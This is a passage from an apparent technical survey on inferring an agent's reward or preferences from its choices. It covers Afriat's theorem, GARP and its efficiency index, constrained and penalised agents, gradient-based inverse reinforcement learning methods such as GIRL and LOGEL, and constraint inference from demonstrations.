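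Two purchases are enough to violate the axiom. Suppose a consumer buys $(1,2)$ at prices $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ at prices $(2,1)$. Each purchase costs 5, and the other bundle would have cost 4, so the choices reveal a strict preference for each bundle over the other. The inequalities become $u_2\le u_1-\xi_1$ and $u_1\le u_2-\xi_2$, and adding them gives $\xi_1+\xi_2\le0$, which is impossible because $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are positive. If the consumer had swapped the bundles, each purchase would have cost 4 and the alternative 5. The data would then satisfy GARP, but only because the alternative was over budget each time, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the bundles.

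Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, treats the theorem as a form of IRL and applies it to radar. A drone's manoeuvres serve as the prices and the radar's settings as the purchases, and the observer tests whether the radar is maximising some utility within a budget. The limit need not be linear, and several known limits can apply at once, because the observer can combine them into one by taking whichever is closest to violation. In this more general version, the utility that explains the data may no longer be concave.

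The theorem gives the observer a set of utility functions. Any increasing transformation of a utility function leads to the same purchases, so Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate is of little use and instead predicts the set of responses to new prices consistent with GARP. With one good, every increasing utility function fits, because the consumer always spends the whole budget on that good. The capped action is such a case, except that a known entropy weight adds a lower bound on the gap.

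Real purchases often violate GARP slightly. Afriat's efficiency index measures how badly they violate it by how far the observer must shrink the budgets in the comparisons before the contradictions disappear. An index of 1 means no shrinking is necessary. In the example above, the index is $4/5=0.8$.

Researchers have used the index to score language models. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that the early model GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in four kinds of budget decision, although these tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT and DeepSeek scored higher than Llama and Qwen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that such results vary with the prompt and the model version, and that a prompt is only an analogue of a budget. A high score is evidence that some objective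 explains the choices, but Andrews stresses that it does not restrict what that objective is, so a consistent model may have a terrible one.

### A budget or a price

The shadow prices $\xi_t$ in Afriat's inequalities can differ from one purchase to the next. *Revealed cardinal preference* (Sákovics, 2013) replaces the budget with a penalty: the consumer may spend any amount but loses $\xi_t$ of utility per unit of money spent. If $\xi_t$ can vary between purchases, the penalty model explains exactly the same data as the budget model. This extends the equivalence between a cap and a well-chosen penalty from one observation to many.

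A consumer's choices can distinguish a budget from a penalty on spending if the price of money, $\xi$, stays constant. In Sákovics's example, a consumer buys good B for 3 when good A costs 1. Later B's price falls to 2, A still costs 1, and the consumer buys A. A budget can explain this, because the consumer may have had less than 2 to spend the second time. A constant penalty can't explain it, because the first purchase requires B to be worth at least $2\xi$ more than A, and the second requires it to be worth at most $\xi$ more.

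A constant price also lets an observer set it to 1 and measure utility in units of money. An increasing transformation that stretches some utility differences more than others may then no longer fit the purchases. Sákovics argues that economists should therefore replace GARP with a stricter test based on a constant price. The argument is stronger for small purchases over a short period, when the value of money to the consumer hardly changes, than for an agent under a hard cap, whose shadow price changes with the cap.

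### Moving the threshold

An observer who can see the same agent under several thresholds may learn the size of the reward gap as well as its sign. Take the agent with rewards 0 and 2 and an entropy weight of 1, and compare it with an agent that has the same rewards but no regulariser:

| Cap on the second action | Probability with entropy | Gaps that fit | Probability without entropy | Gaps that fit |
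|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 or more | 0.60 | 0 or more |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.10 or more | 0.75 | 0 or more |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.73 or more | 0.85 | 0 or more |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | exactly 2 | 0.95 | 0 or more |
| none | 0.88 | exactly 2 | 1.00 | 0 or more |

As the cap loosens, the entropy-regularised agent stays at the cap up to 0.88 and goes no higher. At that point, the observer can calculate the reward gap exactly from the agent's odds, as they could without a cap. Below 0.88, each looser cap raises the lower bound on the gap, while a tighter cap adds nothing to what the observer already knows.

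The agent without entropy takes the second action as often as the cap allows, whether the gap is 0.02 or 200. The delivery robot likewise uses its whole allowance until $b$ reaches 0.09, a threshold that depends on the map and not on the size of the robot's reward.

When an agent without an entropy term can spend its allowance $b$ in more than one way, the order in which it takes up the options as $b$ rises shows which is the better use of the allowance. Suppose doing nothing has reward 0 and cost 0, a second action has reward 2 and cost 1, and a third has reward 3 and cost 2. As $b$ rises from 0 to 2, the agent first mixes doing nothing with the second action, then mixes the second with the third. If the third action's reward were 5, the agent would skip the second, because the third would give more reward per unit of cost. Varying $b$ in this way still gives only inequalities.

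The observer can find an agent's stopping point only if the cap is well above it. After 1,000 choices, an observed frequency near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.01, so the observer could barely distinguish an agent that has stopped at 0.88 from one held at a cap of 0.90, but could easily distinguish it from one held at 0.95. The corresponding standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.1.

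### Overshooting a soft limit

An agent with a quadratic penalty can exceed its threshold, and the size of the excess carries information about the reward. Let $g$ be the reward gap between two actions and $p$ the probability of the second. Without entropy, the agent maximises

$$g\,p-\lambda(p-b)^2,\qquad\text{and therefore chooses}\qquad p=b+\frac{g}{2\lambda},$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With $g=2$, $\lambda=10$ and $b=0.75$, the agent settles at 0.85. An observer who knows $\lambda$ multiplies the overshoot of 0.10 by $2\lambda=20$ and recovers the gap of 2. The same reasoning applies to any smooth decision process. The agent stops where $\nabla_\theta J=2\lambda(B-b)\,\nabla_\theta B$, so $2\lambda(B-b)$ takes the place of the unknown shadow price.

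An observer who doesn't know $\lambda$ can infer only the ratio $g/\lambda$ from the overshoot, since a gap of 4 with $\lambda=20$ leads to the same behaviour. Moving the threshold doesn't help with this agent, because the overshoot is 0.10 wherever the threshold lies, at least until $p$ reaches 1.

With an entropy penalty of known weight, two thresholds are enough. For $\beta=1$ the agent's choice satisfies

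$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=g-2\lambda(p-b).$$

With the same gap and penalty weight as before, the agent chooses $p\approx0.785$ when $b=0.75$ and $p\approx0.666$ when $b=0.60$. These two choices give the observer two linear equations in $g$ and $\lambda$, and solving them yields $g=2$ and $\lambda=10$. The method needs precise data because the two overshoots are only 0.035 and 0.066.

Even when the observer knows $\lambda$, a stiff penalty makes the overshoot too small to measure. The following figures are for the agent without entropy and an observer who estimates $p$ by counting its choices:

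| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Overshoot | Choices needed for a standard error of 10% in $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,275 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 182,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 19 million |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | about 190 billion |

Every tenfold increase in $\lambda$ requires roughly a hundred times as much data. The last row uses the penalty weight from Krishnamurthy and Yin's numerical example. At that weight, an observer who only counts choices cannot distinguish the soft limit from a hard one.

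An agent may also overshoot a limit because it is still training, rather than because its penalty is soft. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that agents trained with the Lagrangian method tend to overshoot their limits and oscillate during training. The multiplier takes time to adjust, so the agent may exceed a limit that it will later respect. An observer who multiplied that temporary excess by $2\lambda$ would get a meaningless number.

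The opposite mistake can occur with the *augmented Lagrangian*, which combines an adjustable multiplier $\xi$ with a quadratic penalty. If the multiplier settles at the true shadow price, it fully offsets the pull of the reward at the threshold, so the final overshoot is zero however small $\lambda$ is. An observer who assumed a purely quadratic penalty would conclude that $g=0$.

### What the objective equals on the boundary

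The third premise of Krishnamurthy and Yin's argument gives the observer gradients at many policies, so the observer does not have to rely on where the agent ends up. The boundary is still useful, because the penalty $\lambda(B-b)^2$ is zero when $B=b$ and the penalised objective equals $J$. The observer can therefore compare the expected rewards of two policies on the boundary without knowing $\lambda$. Anywhere else, the observer would need to know $\lambda$ to add the penalty back and recover $J$.

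With two actions and one cap, the boundary is the single policy $p=b$, so it has no other policy to compare. If there are three actions and the third is capped at $3/4$, the boundary contains every way of dividing the remaining quarter between the first two. The objective along this boundary reveals the difference between the first two rewards, as the entropy-regularised agent's final policy did. It does not reveal how the third reward compares with the others, because the third action has the same probability everywhere on the boundary.

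In principle, the gradient on the boundary gives this missing comparison too. The slope of the penalty is proportional to $B-b$, so it is zero when $B=b$. In the two-action example, the slope of the objective is $g-2\lambda(p-b)$, which equals the gap $g=2$ at $p=b$. But when $\lambda=100{,}000$, the slope is zero when $p$ exceeds $b$ by only 0.00001, and $-2$ at twice that distance. The observer would have to know the policy's position relative to the limit to within about a millionth to measure $g$ to within 10%. Slopes along the boundary don't have this problem, because a step that doesn't change $B$ doesn't change the penalty.

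Both original claims are therefore correct. An observer with gradients from many policies near the constraint boundary can learn how the reward varies along the boundary, but one who sees only the final policy cannot learn how fast the reward rises across it.

This last argument holds only if the penalty's slope is zero at the boundary. Krishnamurthy and Yin use $\lambda(B-b)^2$ in their numerical example, but their general definition has $\lambda(B^2-b)$. Since $b=1$ in the example, this second form is also zero at the boundary, but its slope there is nonzero.

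### When the premises fail

*The constraint may have slack.* This can't happen in Afriat's setting, where more of every good is always better and the consumer spends the whole budget, but it can in a decision process. If the cap on the second action is 0.95, the agent with entropy stops at 0.88, so its policy is not on the boundary. An observer who notices the slack can recover the gap exactly, because $\xi$ is then zero. But the quadratic penalty no longer describes the agent. It penalises falling below the cap as well as exceeding it, so with $\lambda=10$ it would draw the agent up to about 0.92.

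When several constraints are active at once, the reward gradient is a sum of the cost gradients with unknown non-negative weights, so the observer no longer knows even its direction. If the three-action agent also has a cap of 0.15 on the second action, its policy becomes $(0.10,0.15,0.75)$, which the two caps determine completely. The observer could previously recover the gap between the first two rewards exactly, but now knows only that it is at least 0.41.

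Economists meet the same problem in tax data. Where the tax rate rises at some income, the budget line bends, and many people choose to earn exactly that income. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, analyse what this bunching reveals about the *elasticity*, which measures how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. In their model, a person of ability $N$ who faces a tax rate $t$ earns $N(1-t)^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. Suppose the rate rises from 10% to 30% at an income of 10,000. If the elasticity is 0.5, everyone with an ability between about 10,500 and 12,000 earns exactly 10,000. If it is 1, the range runs from about 11,100 to 14,300. The observer sees how many people bunch but not how abilities are distributed within the range, so can't distinguish a wide range with few people in it from a narrow, crowded one.

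Bertanha and colleagues prove that, for any elasticity, some distribution of abilities would produce the observed incomes, so a bend alone cannot identify the elasticity. The estimate therefore depends heavily on assumptions about that distribution. For self-employed married people in United States tax records, the standard method gives an elasticity of 0.77. If the observer assumes only that the density of abilities does not change too steeply, the data give only a lower bound of 0.48. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) also gives only bounds, which rest mainly on the assumption that preferences are convex.

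A lump-sum tax at the threshold is more informative than a bend in the tax schedule. It leaves a range of incomes just above the threshold that nobody chooses, and the person at the upper edge of this gap is indifferent between earning that income and dropping to the threshold. This indifference gives an equation, whereas bunching gives only inequalities, and Bertanha and colleagues show that the equation can determine the elasticity.

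*The agent may keep a safety margin.* Suppose the cap is 0.75 but the agent stays at a probability of 0.70. An observer who takes the cap literally concludes that the constraint is slack, sets $\xi=0$, and infers that the gap is exactly $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. The true gap is 2. This is worse than the usual loss of information at a boundary, because the observer has replaced a correct lower bound with a wrong exact value.

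Moving the cap a little would show whether an agent has real slack or is keeping a margin. An agent with slack would stay where it is, while one keeping a margin would move with the cap. Some training methods may themselves lead an agent to keep a margin. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that the augmented Lagrangian's quadratic term becomes active before the agent violates the cap, which in the notation used here happens once $B$ exceeds $b-\xi/(2\lambda)$.

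*The observer may not know the constraint.* An observer who knows the cost function but not the threshold $b$ can infer $b$ if they are sure that the constraint is active, because $b$ then equals the cost of the observed policy. Afriat's theorem relies on this when it takes each budget to be the amount the consumer spent. Not knowing the cost function is a bigger problem. Without prices, an economist can't tell which other bundles a consumer could have afforded, and so can't infer any preference from a purchase. Likewise, an observer who doesn't know that the second action is capped will mistake the lower bound of 1.10 for the gap itself.

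## Recovering the reward from the policy gradient at the optimum

The last section used the condition $\nabla_\theta J=\xi\,\nabla_\theta B$ to show what an observer cannot learn from an agent's final policy. The observer can also solve this condition for the reward. If no limit is active, the right-hand side is zero, and several methods use only recorded trajectories to search for a reward that makes the left-hand side zero too.

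### The policy gradient theorem

Let the policy depend smoothly on parameters $\theta$. A small change in $\theta$ makes some actions likelier in each state, and it also changes which states the agent reaches later. The second effect seems to require the transition law, but the policy gradient theorem removes that difficulty:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

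Here $Q^\pi$ is the long-run value of an action, defined as before but without an entropy term, so it accounts for later states. The formula multiplies how often the agent takes an action, how good the action is and how much the change in $\theta$ makes the action more likely.

An observer can estimate the gradient without knowing the transition law by averaging over trajectories. REINFORCE, the oldest such estimator, multiplies the rewards collected on each trajectory by the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions taken. Subtracting a suitable constant, called a baseline, from the rewards makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

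Suppose the delivery robot takes Market Street from the depot with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The depot has an occupancy of 0.1, and taking Market Street from there is worth 0.81 more than taking River Road, so the gradient is $0.081\,p(1-p)$. The gradient is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1, because the robot always gains by taking Market Street more often.

### A zero gradient as an equation for the reward

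As in Abbeel and Ng's method, let the reward be a weighted sum of $q$ known features, with weights $w$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J=Gw,$$

where column $i$ of the matrix $G$ is the gradient of the expected total of feature $i$. If the agent is optimal and free to vary its parameters, $Gw=0$. The observer computes $G$ once and solves for $w$, without having to work out the best policy for each candidate reward.

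For example, a cart tries to stay on a line. At each step it removes a fraction $k$ of its distance from the line. The reward subtracts $w_1$ times the squared distance and $w_2$ times the squared correction. If the cart starts at distance 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the two feature totals are

$$J_1=-\frac{1}{1-0.9(1-k)^2},\qquad J_2=k^2J_1,$$

leaving out the factor $1-\gamma$. An observer who sees $k=0.5$ finds that the slopes of these totals are 1.50 and $-0.92$. Correcting more strongly would bring the cart closer to the line but cost more effort, and at the cart's optimum the two effects cancel. The equation $1.50\,w_1-0.92\,w_2=0$ gives weights in the ratio 11 to 18.

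Like Ng and Russell's inequalities, the equation holds for the all-zero reward and for any rescaled solution. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, therefore require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to one. This fixes the scale, but the observer must know in advance whether the agent likes or dislikes each feature. The observer must also remove any feature whose total doesn't depend on the policy, such as a constant or a potential-shaping term, because its column in $G$ is zero and putting all the weight on it would solve the equation.

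### From matching a policy to minimising a gradient

In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (first presented in 2007), Neu and Szepesvári (2012) took the gradient with respect to the reward's parameters rather than the policy's. Their method computes a near-optimal policy for a candidate reward, measures how far its action probabilities are from the expert's, and changes the reward weights to reduce the difference.

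They tested the method on a 10 by 10 grid, with five reward features and ten expert trajectories of 100 steps each. A *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes, coped best with poorly described features. The table gives the average squared error in the action probabilities, with Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin algorithm for comparison:

| Features given to the learner | Plain gradient | Natural gradient | Maximum margin |
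|---|---|---|---|
| The true ones | 0.0011 | 0.0051 | 0.0473 |
| Linear mixtures of the true ones | 0.0256 | 0.0000 | 0.0702 |
| The true ones plus random noise | 0.1377 | 0.0163 | 0.2473 |

Neu and Szepesvári name the main obstacle themselves: the method has to solve a full decision problem many times.

Pirotta and Restelli's method, gradient inverse reinforcement learning (GIRL), avoids this by minimising the length of $Gw$ over the permitted weights. This minimisation is convex, so a standard solver can find the best weights. A faster version for linear rewards calculates the solutions of $Gw=0$ directly. On a five-dimensional control problem with 1,000 trajectories, the direct version took under 1.7 seconds, while the iterative minimisation took between 257 and 3,613 seconds, depending on the gradient estimator.

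The control problems were larger versions of the cart problem, with up to 20 dimensions and randomly drawn expert weights. When the learner knew the expert's policy, a few trajectories were enough to approximate the weights well. The baseline mattered so much that, in two dimensions, GIRL had a larger error with 1,000 trajectories and no baseline than with ten trajectories and a baseline.

The observer usually doesn't know the expert's policy and must first fit one to the recorded behaviour. Pirotta and Restelli tested this on the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Their expert took a random action 10% of the time. With very few samples, the recovered reward led to shorter trips than those produced by four competing methods. With more data, it ranked in the middle because it favoured arriving at the goal slowly.

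### Noise in the gradients

An estimated $G$ has sampling error, which matters little if the true gradients are large. In the cart example, an error of 0.1 either way in the second slope moves the inferred $w_1$ from its true value of 0.38 to 0.35 or 0.40. If both slopes were ten times smaller, the same error would move it to 0 or 0.56.

Pirotta and Restelli prove a bound with the same behaviour. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in any feature's gradient, and let $\rho$ be the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the shape whose corners are the estimated gradients. The distance between the true and the recovered weights is then at most

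$$\sqrt{2\Bigl(1-\sqrt{1-(\varepsilon/\rho)^2}\Bigr)},$$

which is close to $\varepsilon/\rho$ when the errors are small. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\rho$, the bound equals the greatest distance between any two permitted sets of weights and guarantees nothing. The radius is small if the gradients are short, but also if they are long and nearly parallel.

Agents that rarely vary their behaviour produce small gradients. If the delivery robot takes Market Street on 99.9% of its trips, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001, and the gradient is almost zero for any reward of ordinary size.

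Noise also tends to leave $Gw=0$ with no solution at all. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, let each entry of the estimated matrix $\hat G$ move until an exact solution exists, and let uncertain entries move further. This amounts to minimising

$$(\hat Gw)^{\top}\,\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Gw)\bigr]^{-1}\,\hat Gw,$$

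which measures the gradient relative to its own sampling error. The price is that the problem is no longer convex in general. Their bound on the expected error in the weights shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of trajectories $n$, and grows in inverse proportion to the smallest non-zero singular value of the true $G$.

In a grid world with true weights in the ratio 1 to 100 to 0, 30 trajectories were enough to recover the weights almost exactly. In another experiment, agents tried to reach a goal without stepping in puddles. One agent always passed the puddles on one side, and another always passed them on the other. The method couldn't recover the right weights from the first agent alone, but it did so after grouping the two together, because each policy contributes its own equations for the same $w$. With 100 trajectories per agent, it took 1.5 seconds, compared with 93 seconds for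 a method that has to plan.

Ramponi and colleagues also applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts to infer why their owners repost. One group, with a weight of 0.78 on the popularity of the post, turned out to be commercial accounts. The result is plausible, but it cannot confirm the weights because nobody knows these users' true rewards.

Very good behaviour can leave too little variation in the features to recover the reward. In *Learning to Drive via Apprenticeship Learning and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Braghin and Wang (2020) applied GIRL to data from a person driving in a simulator and stopping at a sign. The reward had three penalties, for stopping badly, speeding, and harsh braking or acceleration, and GIRL gave them weights of 0.55, 0.16 and 0.29. A flawless driver would incur no penalties, so all the features would be zero. The researchers therefore included 30 badly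 driven trajectories among the 150. These supplied variation but undermined the assumption that the driver was optimal, so the weights may partly reflect the choice of bad examples.

### When a zero gradient misleads

A gradient is zero at a maximum, but also at a minimum or a saddle point. Suppose a driver keeps as close to the centre of the lane as the policy's parameters allow, and one feature is the squared distance from the centre. The driver minimises this feature, so its gradient is zero, and an observer can put all the reward weight on it and conclude that the driver wants to leave the lane.

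Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use second derivatives to guard against this. They construct reward features that make the gradient zero, discard those for which the policy is at a saddle point, and reverse the sign of those for which it is at a minimum. From those that remain, they favour the rewards under which a small departure from the policy most reduces the expected return. In a simulated taxi problem with 100 expert trajectories, an agent learned faster from the recovered reward than from the true one. The recovered reward is therefore useful for training, but it evidently differs from the expert's own.

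The number of policy parameters limits how much the observer can learn. In a problem with $n$ states and $m$ actions per state, Metelli and colleagues show that a policy supplies at most $n(m-1)$ independent equations, however many parameters it has. That leaves at least $n$ degrees of freedom in the reward, as in Cao and colleagues' result for entropy-regularised agents.

The observer's policy class must contain the agent's policy. Otherwise the fitted policy will differ from the agent's, and the true reward's gradient may not be zero there. Pirotta and Restelli tried three classes on an expert whose average action was a linear function of the state. A cubic polynomial contains that policy and worked well. With five bell-shaped functions, which can only approximate it, two of the gradient estimators still improved steadily with more data, but the third did not improve even with 1,000 trajectories.

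A policy class can also be too flexible. Suppose the agent can vary only one parameter but the observer's model has five. At the agent's optimum, the gradient of its true reward is zero in the one direction the agent can vary, but the gradient's components in the other four may take any value.

An entropy penalty causes a related error. The robot with $\beta=1$ takes Market Street on only 69% of its trips, although that route is worth more. An observer who models its choice with the single parameter above and sets the gradient to zero will wrongly conclude that the two routes are equally good. The correct equation is $Gw=\nabla_\theta f$, where $f$ is the penalty. If $\beta$ is known, this equation also fixes the scale of the weights. GIRL without this term suits agents that cannot adjust their own randomness, such as a controller with a fixed amount of noise in its actions.

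Choosing the features is a separate problem. In *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) compare several sets of features by adding a complexity penalty to the size of the gradient. But they compute the loss on each trajectory separately before averaging, so the agent's random actions can keep the average above zero even for the true reward.

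### An agent at its limit

GIRL assumes a free agent. For an agent with active cost limits, let each column of a matrix $D$ be the gradient of one active cost. The optimality conditions then become

$$Gw=D\xi,\qquad \xi\ge 0,$$

with one shadow price for each active limit. The observer can minimise the length of $Gw-D\xi$ over $w$ and $\xi$ together. The problem stays convex, because both unknowns enter linearly.

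Suppose the policy has two parameters and the reward two features. The feature gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so each parameter raises one feature, and the cost gradient is $(1,2)$. The equation becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\ w_2\end{pmatrix}=\xi\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. Raising the second parameter uses up the allowance twice as fast, so the agent would only have stopped here if the second feature were worth twice as much. With weights that sum to one, $w=(1/3,2/3)$ and $\xi=1/3$.

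An observer who ignores the limit looks for the weights that give the shortest gradient. Here the gradient $Gw$ equals $w$, and the shortest vector whose entries sum to one is $(1/2,1/2)$. Its length is 0.71, against 0.75 for the true weights, so the observer picks the wrong weights by a small margin.

The wrong answer also depends on the units of the parameters. If the observer measures the second parameter in units twice as large, the second component of every gradient doubles. The feature gradients are then $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the cost gradient is $(1,4)$. The constrained equation still gives a ratio of 1 to 2, but minimising the gradient without the limit now gives 4 to 1.

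In this example the observer at least gets a warning, because no permitted weights bring the gradient to zero. Pirotta and Restelli list three reasons this can happen: the features cannot express the true reward, the expert is not optimal, or there are too few samples. A fourth is that the observer has left out an active limit.

The warning disappears if one of the features measures the cost. With a third feature that rewards low cost and has gradient $(-1,-2)$, the weights $(1/4,1/2,1/4)$ make the total gradient exactly zero without assuming a cost limit. The observer still gets the ratio of the first two weights right, but mistakes the limit for a dislike of the cost. Including $D\xi$ in the equation doesn't settle this, because any weight on the third feature from 0 to $1/4$ then fits, with the shadow price falling from $1/3$ to 0 as that weight rises. Similarly, the weight of 0.16 on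 Huang and colleagues' speeding penalty could reflect the driver's own preference or obedience to the speed limit.

Each active constraint adds an unknown Lagrange multiplier. To determine $q$ reward weights and $m$ multipliers up to a common scale, the observer generally needs $q+m-1$ independent equations, and therefore at least that many policy parameters.

### Residual methods in optimal control

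Control engineers solve the same kind of equation in *inverse optimal control*, where the agent chooses a sequence of control inputs, such as the forces on a robot arm. The observer differentiates with respect to each input instead of the policy parameters. This requires a model of the system's dynamics, which GIRL does not need. *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (2023) states the resulting conditions, with unknown objective weights and a separate multiplier for every constraint at every time step.

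Real demonstrations rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so many methods minimise the *residual*, the amount by which the demonstrations violate them. Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2018), in *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, show that their version of this minimisation is convex if the objective is linear in its unknown parameters. They recorded three people who each held one end of an object while a robot changed its position. A quadratic objective with limits on shoulder movement predicted the arm movements well, and the fitted model differed for each person.

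Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, turn the problem round. They assume that the observer knows the objective and wants to find the constraint, a straight boundary that the system must not cross. Their residual is the squared length of the gradient equation's error plus a term that penalises a positive multiplier wherever the constraint has slack. The unknown boundary and the unknown multipliers appear as a product, so the problem is not convex in both together. With either one fixed, though, it is a least-squares problem. The algorithm therefore alternates:

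1. Start from a random boundary.
2. Keep the boundary fixed and find the non-negative multipliers with the smallest residual.
3. Keep the multipliers fixed and find the boundary with the smallest residual that no demonstration crosses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

If the number of constraints is unknown, a greedy version adds one boundary at a time until the residual stops falling appreciably.

Papadimitriou and Li tested this on a two-dimensional navigation task with two boundaries, using one or ten eight-step demonstrations. With ten, the method recovered most of the permitted region. An earlier method from Chou, Ozay and Berenson's *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) identified only rectangles around the demonstrated paths, and wrongly admitted about as much forbidden territory as the new method. With a single noisy demonstration,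 the new method sometimes placed one of the boundaries badly. In a simulated robot-arm task, it worked even when the arm only roughly followed the optimal path, although the residual was higher.

The paper proves that the alternation converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution, and suggests running it from several random starts. The proof needs each step to have a unique solution, which a small penalty on the boundary and the multipliers guarantees. The simulations set the penalty on the multipliers to zero, so the proof applies to those runs only if the multipliers were unique without it.

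## Recovering the reward by watching an agent learn

An agent that has finished learning shows only one policy, at which the gradient of its objective is either zero or balanced by its constraints. While the agent is still learning, the gradient is not zero. If the agent follows the gradient, an observer can infer its value at a different point from each change of policy.

The cart in the last section corrects a fraction $k$ of its distance from a line, and its reward has weights $w_1$ on distance and $w_2$ on correction. Suppose it learns by *gradient ascent*, so that each update adds $\eta$ times the gradient to $k$, where $\eta$ is the *learning rate*. An observer sees one update raise $k$ by 0.0265 from 0.2, and a later one raise it by 0.0109 from 0.3. The slopes of the two feature totals are 8.01 and $-0.62$ at the first point, and 4.03 and $-0.71$ at the second, so

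$$8.01\,\eta w_1-0.62\,\eta w_2=0.0265,\qquad 4.03\,\eta w_1-0.71\,\eta w_2=0.0109 .$$

Solving these gives the correct ratio of weights, about 11 to 18. The observer didn't need to know $\eta$ or wait for the cart to reach its optimum. The all-zero reward no longer fits, because a cart with that reward would never have changed $k$.

An agent's updates can also reveal information about the reward that a constraint hides in the final policy. For the agent with rewards 0 and 2, an entropy weight of 1 and a cap of $3/4$ on the probability of the second action, an observer can infer from the final policy only that the reward gap $g$ is at least 1.10. If $\theta$ is the logarithm of the odds of the second action, the gradient below the cap is $p(1-p)(g-\theta)$. An agent that starts at $p=1/2$ with step size $\eta=0.1$ therefore raises $\theta$ by 0.05 in its first update, from which the observer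 can calculate that $g=2$.

This works if the agent ignores the cap until reaching it. An agent trained with the Lagrangian method instead subtracts a multiplier times the cost gradient from every update, and the multiplier changes during training. Each update therefore adds one unknown, the multiplier's current value, and one equation per policy parameter. With two or more parameters, further updates can still narrow down the reward.

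### Reward weights from successive policies

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, give a further reason to watch an agent learn. A driver practising on a new circuit gets into many situations, some dangerous, and the observer sees which ones the driver learns to avoid. An expert hardly ever enters those situations.

Their method, LOGEL, assumes a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. As before, column $i$ of the matrix $G_t$ is the gradient of the expected total of feature $i$, now at the learner's policy after $t$ updates. A learner that follows the gradient changes its parameters by $\Delta_t=\eta_tG_tw$. The observer looks for the weights that best predict all $m$ observed changes,

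$$\min_w\;\sum_{t=1}^{m}\bigl\lVert\Delta_t-\eta_t\,G_t\,w\bigr\rVert^2,$$

which is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

$$\hat w=\Bigl(\sum_t\eta_t^2\,G_t^\top G_t\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_t\eta_t\,G_t^\top\Delta_t .$$

The inverse exists only if the observed updates, taken together, respond differently to every feature. If they don't, adding a small penalty on the size of the weights still gives a single answer, though the penalty partly determines it.

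An observer who has only trajectories must first fit a policy to each batch and then estimate $G_t$ from the same data. If the learning rates are also unknown, LOGEL alternates between finding the best weights for the current rates and the best rates for the current weights, and both steps have exact solutions. Doubling every rate and halving every weight predicts the same updates, so this version cannot recover the scale of the reward.

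The paper's error bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories per policy. Watching more updates shrinks only part of the bound, because errors in the estimated gradients bias the weights in a way that more updates don't remove.

The first tests used a grid world with five kinds of area, whose true reward weights were $-3$, $-1$, $-5$, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the learner's parameters and had enough trajectories to estimate the gradient well, it could recover the weights from a single update. With only five 20-step trajectories per policy, using several updates made up for the noise, and the predicted bias did not appear.

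In a second test, the observer also had to estimate the learners' policies. Only one of the four learners used a policy-gradient method. Another used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and the other two used entropy-regularised algorithms. LOGEL recovered the weights in all four cases. An earlier method by Jacq and colleagues, who introduced the problem in 2019, assumes that an entropy-regularised learner improves at every step. It failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more updates than LOGEL for two of the others.

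The last tests used a simulated arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and a simulated one-legged robot that hops (Hopper). The learners used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and the observer watched updates 10 to 20 because the earlier ones were too noisy. Ramponi and colleagues then trained a new agent on the recovered reward and measured its performance on the true reward.

The paper judged these rewards by the behaviour they produced, not by comparing the weights directly. LOGEL's rewards led to good behaviour on both robots, although the new agent learned more slowly on Reacher. The earlier method failed on Hopper. LOGEL had an advantage in this comparison because it used hand-picked features, while the earlier method had to learn a whole neural network. Hopper had only two features, so LOGEL only had to find the ratio between their weights.

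*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also uses only the agent's states and actions. It assumes that the agent learns by REINFORCE with a known and sufficiently small learning rate, but small updates are hard to detect from behaviour. If an update raises the probability of an action from 0.50 to 0.51, an observer who counts choices needs about 500,000 of them before the update and another 500,000 after it to measure that change to within 10%. Halving the learning rate quadruples both numbers.

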